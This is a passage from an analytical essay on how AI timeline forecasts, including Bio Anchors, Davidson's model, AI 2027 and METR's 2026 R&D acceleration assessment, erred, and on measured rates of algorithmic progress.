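Faster spending brings the date forward by only a few months. Spending can grow 200-fold before it hits the ceiling, and in Cotra's version it does so by 2040, so hitting the ceiling in 2030 instead makes almost no difference by 2048. Algorithmic progress has no comparable ceiling within this period, so an error in its rate keeps compounding. Alexander reaches the same conclusion by a different route, writing that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

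### Where the 1.3 came from

Cotra acknowledged, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models that came after AlexNet, which had greatly advanced the field in 2012, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had therefore halved roughly every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

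Cotra had two other figures to compare this with. Hernandez and Brown reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised Cotra, said that an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose not to examine the survey in detail because most of it predated modern AI methods.

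Cotra then lengthened the halving time. Researchers had been competing directly on image recognition, where success was easy to measure. Nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI, so gains there would have to come indirectly. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time instead.

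Both the study and the adjustment for caution made the rate too low. With the study's rate of 1.7x a year, the simplified calculation gives 2040 instead of 2048, so the adjustment accounts for about eight of the fifteen years between 2033 and 2048, and the study accounts for the other seven.

The study measured its own subject well enough, but Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the compute it required, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. Estimates of algorithmic progress have kept changing since, and even the 3x estimate is uncertain.

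Davidson repeated the error even though he noted that most measurements had algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. He used the same "conservative assumption" of 2.5 years as Bio Anchors, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Progress of 3x a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, which is faster than any rate in the range he mentioned. Davidson took both this parameter and the compute requirement from Bio Anchors, so the two forecasts' misses count as little more than one independent miss.

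### Crox's two corrections

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, starting from its best-guess settings, which put full automation of the economy at around 2040.

| Change | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of what AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox replaced the model's predicted growth in inputs with the faster growth that Epoch AI had since measured. Algorithmic progress could not be entered directly, because the model calculates it from research effort, with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. Crox therefore made effort grow by 2.4x a year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. This reproduces the measured progress, but the growth rate for effort was chosen only to produce that result.

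The other change concerns how far AI had already come. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (plausible range 1 to 10%), and put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective operations. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective operations, so going from 2.5% should take a little over five. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10³² operations, rather than the 10³⁶ Davidson had assumed.

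Nobody has measured that 2.5%. Crox cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the best models of late 2024 did as well on research engineering problems as human experts working for about four hours. The experts did better than the models when they had more time. It isn't clear what share of a researcher's job that represents, and Crox says the estimate is hard to ground in data. The new requirement for full automation depends on both this guess and Davidson's guess about the gap.

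Alexander's summary gives the audit too much credit. He writes that Davidson's model produces a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone yield late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from Crox's judgement about present-day automation, which may well be right but is a new forecast rather than a check of the old one.

Together, the corrections move the date by less than the sum of their separate effects. Cutting the requirement by four orders of magnitude brings the date forward by about ten years if growth is 2.5x a year, but by less than four years if growth is 12x.

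Crox's headline forecast was "around 2030", after he allowed for a slowdown in spending and averaged over several scenarios. The central scenario put full automation in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one put it in 2035. The aggressive scenario assumed that 2024's systems could already do 10% of research tasks and put full automation by the end of 2026, which was too early.

### The objections

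Several people criticised Bio Anchors years before its inputs looked wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that it treated the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers rather than ranges that could change over time, which made the model overconfident. Alexander agrees, noting that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. Using a range would not alone have corrected the central estimate. But if Cotra had let algorithmic progress vary from 1.3x to 3x, the forecast date would have varied by about fifteen years, making it obvious that this parameter deserved more research.

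The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computation, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for almost any method. Alexander replied that this is one background assumption among many, and that calculating a date from it was useful. The assumption also turned out not to matter much, because AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Nostalgebraist's better criticism, made almost in passing, was that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image recognition and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

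Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is a poor basis for estimating the amount a program needs. In his view, developers would probably reach human-level AI by some route nobody yet knew, and Cotra's parameters would be meaningless for that route. He also expected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop helping at about the level of GPT-4.

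Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky reads the forecast as a soft upper limit on the arrival date. If one brute-force route to transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, so a new method would only bring the date forward. This is a good defence of the method, but it implies that the median is likely to be late. Cotra had considered the same argument, but decided that other sources of error pushed the opposite way and that the result was best read as a rough central estimate. The forecast's error therefore can't be excused by treating it as a soft limit.

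Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Forecasts that followed this rule would resemble the IEA's flat solar line. Karnofsky doubts that past forecasts fit the rule closely, and his own median was forty years away. Later revisions don't fit it either. Cotra's median was 32 years away in 2020, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040, 18 years away.

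Alexander and his critics still disagree about whether a new method has appeared. Alexander thinks it has not. He sees one relevant break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and considers it too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky predicted. Critics of his review reply that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 and still improved a lot. A counter-argument is that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gave a one-off gain of perhaps two years and left the trend much as it was.

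The critics have a point even if the gain was one-off, because effective compute, as Cotra and Davidson used it, covers only training. If much of the progress since 2024 came from computation that models use while answering, then a corrected Bio Anchors agrees with today's forecasts partly by luck.

The same critics object to averaging the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms with no obvious bearing on how to build an AI. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. But two implausible estimates that happen to cancel don't make the middle one more reliable. Multiplying many uncertain factors works when the errors are modest and independent. If five factors are each off by 2x in random directions,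 the total error is typically less than 5x, but if all five are off in the same direction, it is 32x. Alexander himself says that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction.

One suggestion is that social pressure had settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date seemed reasonable again. Alexander doubts this because she had essentially one study to draw on, which left little freedom to choose the rate. But her 2022 revision shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so the model could have given other dates.

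In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that badly founded timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. A commenter in the same discussion replied that only Bio Anchors had a median of about thirty years. Davidson's median was shorter, and another of the organisation's reports had a much longer one. The commenter added that the medians made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon, in which case they would have more influence over the outcome.

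We can't test whether social pressure affected forecasts in 2020, but forecasters did record deliberate caution. Karnofsky writes that he and Cotra were both inclined to adjust "in a conservative direction", because a claim that AI would soon transform the world carried the burden of proof. Cotra lengthened the halving time for algorithms, which pushes the forecast date later, and Davidson kept her figure because it was conservative.

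## Have later AI timeline models erred in one direction?

Cotra and Davidson chose cautious inputs, and their dates now look late. The best-known forecasts since then came from people who expected AI much sooner. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has since graded the scenario's dated predictions and issued four new editions of its forecasts, which makes its errors unusually easy to track. It has erred in both directions, since most measurable quantities fell behind the scenario in 2025, but by late 2026 AI seemed to be speeding up research much more than the group's model had predicted.

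### From task length to an automated coder

The group's forecasts start from a measurement by METR, the organisation whose tests Crox used. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. A logistic curve relates the model's chance of success to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

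Time horizons have grown quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

In its original form, the AI Futures Model turned this trend into dates roughly as follows:

1. The modeller fits a curve that relates time horizon to effective compute.
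2. The modeller guesses the horizon at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group calls such a system an automated coder, and the curve gives the effective compute it needs.
3. The model projects effective compute from trends in computing power, research staff and algorithms.
4. The model adds AI's work to that of the human researchers. As AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, which the group calls research taste, algorithms improve faster and later milestones move closer.

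Step 4 is the kind of feedback that many energy models left out by taking the cost of solar panels as given. Step 2 is the weakest, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much less effective compute each doubling of the horizon will take than the last, and this can change the predicted date enormously.

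In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, responded to these problems by adding two other ways of setting the requirement. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

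The starting uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The same formula gives May 2027 if the uplift in August was 4x and the doubling time was 3.5 months, and May 2029 if they were 1.2x and five months.

The other addition uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar measure). This has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The modellers extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed that growth would soon slow to between five- and sevenfold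 a year. The IEA and Greenpeace both underestimated solar power by assuming that a fast trend was about to slow. There is more reason to assume it here, because revenue of $30 billion growing tenfold a year would exceed the output of the world economy within four years.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, so they were not independent, and he and his co-authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

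### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

*AI 2027* made predictions about software benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantity's pace of progress with the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a quantity predicted to grow tenfold in a year would grow about 4.5-fold.

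| Quantity | Predicted in *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The clearest overestimate was for software benchmarks, where scores rose only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. AI's uplift to AI research was also behind the prediction, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting value. Most qualitative predictions held up. For instance, computer-using agents appeared on schedule and struggled to find users, as predicted.

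Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 0.65 by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They raised the overall figure to about 0.75 in July 2026 as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

An error in a graph complicates the comparison further. METR's 80% time horizon for coding has grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting group's April 2025 model at *AI 2027* speed. But the graph that the group originally shared mistakenly showed a curve about 1.6 times as fast as that run, and the time horizon has grown only 0.66 times as fast as the graphed curve. An audit of published forecasts should use 0.66, which suggests overoptimism, while a test of the underlying model should use 1.04, which suggests that the model did well on this measure.

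*AI 2027* also depicted faster progress than its authors' central forecast. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, but the group kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The most likely year comes before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as these forecasts do. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for an automated coder has its 10th percentile in June 2027, its median in January 2030 and its 90th percentile in 2070. A scenario built around the most likely year will usually predict events too early, even if the underlying forecast is unbiased.

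Kokotajlo uses the grading to correct his forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This correction holds only if the pace stays roughly constant.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

One group's scenario can't show whether forecasters in general err in the same direction. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025.

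| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
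| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the median forecasts for benchmarks were close, with errors in both directions. The main exception was Cybench, where forecasts were too low. Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest their models were good at hacking. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

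The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. Respondents underestimated revenue by 0.9 doublings, forecasting only about half the actual amount, and overestimated public concern by 1.7. They underestimated revenue even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those respondents scored about as well as the ones who expected such machines later.

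About half of the revenue error came from old data. The $4.7 billion starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Solar cost projections that started from outdated prices had the same problem.

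The rest of the error came from growth, which was about 4.8x. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the leading companies' total revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI was growing at 3 to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If OpenAI starts at $5.5 billion and grows 3.5x a year, while Anthropic starts at $0.9 billion and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.4x in the first year and 5.6x in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecast that extrapolates the total will therefore be too low, and so will the next year's forecast if it is made the same way.

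*AI 2027* came much closer on revenue, but it covered only OpenAI and was written with several more months of data. The survey also covers a single year, in which one surprise could have affected several answers. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly from its own followers.

### Longer, then shorter

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would do less to speed up research before coding was fully automated.

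The next two editions moved the dates back. These are the medians for an automated coder:

| Edition | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from revised assumptions about time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

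A simplified calculation shows the effect of each change. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The shorter doubling time alone reduces this to 50 months, and the lower requirement alone reduces it to 60. Together they reduce it to 44. Most of the difference comes from the growth rate, as it did when Alexander and Crox corrected the earlier compute-based forecasts.

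In August, Lifland looked back at the model behind *AI 2027*, which had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than an automated coder, for December 2028. He had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. Within three months, he had come to expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027.

### The November miss

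He changed his mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

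In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated a 1.7x speed-up in research from AI. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly supply.

The August edition of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The uplift to AI research had been among the quantities furthest behind schedule in the earlier gradings, so the error reversed direction within a year. The December 2025 edition had moved dates later partly because of smaller assumed speed-ups of this kind.

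Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the automated-coder level. The August model has a setting for how automation spreads across coding tasks. AI may master most tasks early and then struggle with the many hard ones that remain, or it may master nearly all of them within a short span of capability. With a short span, most of the speed-up arrives suddenly and is hard to predict from earlier years' data.

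Research taste is another possible explanation. When the group kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, AI in the typical run chose experiments as well as a median researcher by September 2026, which was better than in the group's simple extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also surprised by the size of the speed-up, and thinks it might come from stronger coding uplift, better research performance or something else.

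The group then moved its forecasts much earlier. All its authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

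Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Fewer than one in 25 runs of the full model matched METR's estimate, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, and those that did had a median of February 2027. That median therefore depends on parameter combinations that the group had considered unlikely three months earlier. The dates were later when the runs also had to match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026.

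### How solid is the 1.7x?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

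The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

A faster trend can also be hard to distinguish from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. A jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while faster growth brings dates further in the future forward by more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump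 with no change in trend, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

Even if progress has doubled in speed, AI may not be the main cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major explanation, but not faster growth in experiment computation. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises the economist's objection that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computation to work with. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, implies that doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would speed up progress by 1.24x with no change in AI's contribution.

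Tadepalli also distrusts employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a 7x speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers to a speed-up of about 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12x for overall progress, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

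Multiplying that by the 1.24x from experiments gives about 1.4x, which equals METR's estimate for all developers and is well below its 1.9x estimate for Anthropic. The match may be a coincidence. OpenAI's question also compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed.

Others largely accept METR's report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She works at METR, though not on this assessment. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people are overreacting. But he was surprised that METR's finding surprised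 so many people, because the AI companies had been describing the same thing for months. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What so few editions can show

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later once and earlier three times, all within a year. That is a much shorter record than the IEA's two decades of low solar forecasts, and nobody yet knows when an automated coder will arrive. The three moves towards earlier dates were probably not independent, because all of them relied heavily on Anthropic's progress in 2026. The first drew on Claude Opus 4.6, the second on Anthropic's employee surveys and the third on METR's assessment. The group may also have reacted too strongly to one year of fast progress. Tadepalli suspects that people update more readily on evidence of fast progress than of slow progress, which would bias forecasts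 towards early dates.

METR's time horizons have grown faster than it first estimated, which looks more like the solar record. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. At that rate, o1's 40 minutes would have grown to 2.7 hours after 14 months, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours by then. The error is −2.2 doublings, as large as the IEA's 2010 error for solar in 2017, but it developed in 14 months instead of seven years. The comparison uses two leading models rather than a fitted trend, so the exact size of the error means little. But the post *METR Time Horizons* also finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months in models from 2025, and the AI Futures Project's later estimate implies that the 5.5 months it gave in December 2025 was already too slow.

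A single change in the trend may explain all of these low forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, around when developers began to train models to reason at length. Forecasters who expect fast progress could still be too early, as they were in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's time horizon that month was about three hours.

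The evidence of lasting bias would be stronger if forecasters repeated the error when they already knew about the acceleration. The November 2026 edition starts from the faster pace, as the IEA's later editions started from higher solar installations. If AI again speeds up research more than that edition predicts, a one-time change in the trend will no longer explain the misses. The group will have erred in the other direction if the superhuman researcher does not arrive by 2028.

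## Does AI progress follow a learning curve?

The AI Futures Project revised its growth rates several times in a year, while the learning rate of solar modules has stayed at about 23% since 1976. AI progress would be much easier to forecast if it had a similar constant. Wright's law requires a unit of output that stays the same from year to year, a cost per unit, and a count of all the units ever produced. Solar capacity, measured in watts, meets these conditions. The right unit for AI is less obvious, but it could be an arithmetic operation or a fixed level of performance. A forecaster could also use the computation needed to reach that level in place of a cost in dollars.

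### Computation per dollar

Computation is the easiest of these to measure because an operation is a fairly stable unit and chips have prices. A dollar has lately bought about 35% more computation each year. If cumulative sales of computation grew fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the computation used in large training runs, Wright's exponent would be ln 1.35 ÷ ln 4, or 0.22, and the learning rate would be 14%. But AI chips come from an industry that had already made processors for decades. If that industry's cumulative output grew by only 50% a year, the same fall in price would imply a learning rate of 40%.

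The larger problem is that computation is an input to AI, as silicon is to a solar panel. Cotra's Bio Anchors report predicted the price of computation almost exactly, but its date for transformative AI still looks about twenty years too late.

### The price of a given score

Users care more about what it costs to get a task done. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run AI models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks cover advanced science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. The researchers recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied the price per token (a word or part of one) by the number of tokens each model used. They then fitted this equation:

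log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98 to 99% counts for more than going from 50 to 51%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for a given score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the price halves every four or five months, whereas the price of solar modules took more than five years to halve.

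Other reasonable methods give very different rates. An earlier study found that token prices were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but newer models use many more tokens to answer a question, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. The rate also varies with the score. On the science benchmark, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

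Some of the fall in price comes from competition reducing profit margins. To exclude this, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell access to. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason at greater length. So AI is getting cheaper only for buyers who are content with last year's performance.

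Wright's law also requires a production count, and nobody publishes one for answers at a given level of quality. Even with a count, the learning rate would depend on where the count started. Suppose models give a billion answers at a new level within a year, and the price falls tenfold. The learning rate is 11% if the count starts from the first thousand answers (20 doublings), but 21% if it starts from the first million (10 doublings). The price of a given score is therefore easier to forecast with the generalised Moore's law, which uses dates instead of a production count.

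### The computation needed to reach a given level

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks:

1. They put models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. A model scores 50% when C equals D.
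2. They related capability to training computation F with the equation C = k log F + b. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. The average was 0.168.
3. They attributed any capability that computation did not explain to b, the quality of the algorithms. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
4. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) a year, or about 6.

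The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms accounted for a little over half of it.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain because k comes from three families of four models each. If k is lower, computation explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. With training computation growing fourfold a year, covering the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast would take 20 years at a factor of 1, 9 years at the central estimate of 6, and 5 years at a factor of 50.

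The estimate also changes with the choice of models. Ho and his co-authors get a factor of 9 if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability.

### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single yearly factor means assuming that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, considered whether the proportion varies with the size of the run and found the effect negligible. It estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

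Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that saving by experiment. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, but the combined gain was smaller because the improvements partly overlap.

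They found most of the missing progress when they varied the size of the training run. After 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 8 at one level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the advantage reaches 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

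If an algorithm's advantage grows with computation, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new algorithms. In the researchers' example, developers use the same modern design every year but train it with increasing amounts of computation. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 63% a year, but it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so progress measured against the Transformer is zero. A forecaster who chooses an old baseline will therefore measure rapid gains that today's developers can't add to their current methods.

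The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The experiments also exclude reasoning and other advances since then. But they varied computation and algorithms separately, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* had to infer the effect of scale from published models, in which both improved together.

The estimates, expressed as yearly factors, measure somewhat different things:

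| Source | Performance held constant | Period | Computation falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8x a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1x a year |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | Up to 2025 | 6x a year |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark scores of open models | 2024–2025 | 3x a year |

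The first three rows cover the computation used to train a model, and the last covers the computation used to run it. Benchmark scores also include gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Measures of text prediction mostly don't capture those gains. The higher benchmark estimate may therefore reflect a wider definition of progress as well as a faster pace.

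Comparing two companies can give an even larger number. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching the open-weight base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation. This figure measures the gap between two developers, so it isn't a yearly rate.

### What Anthropic's chief science officer says

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to data that outsiders must estimate. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that were then the most capable in the world. Cotra had expected the largest training run of 2025 to use four times that amount.

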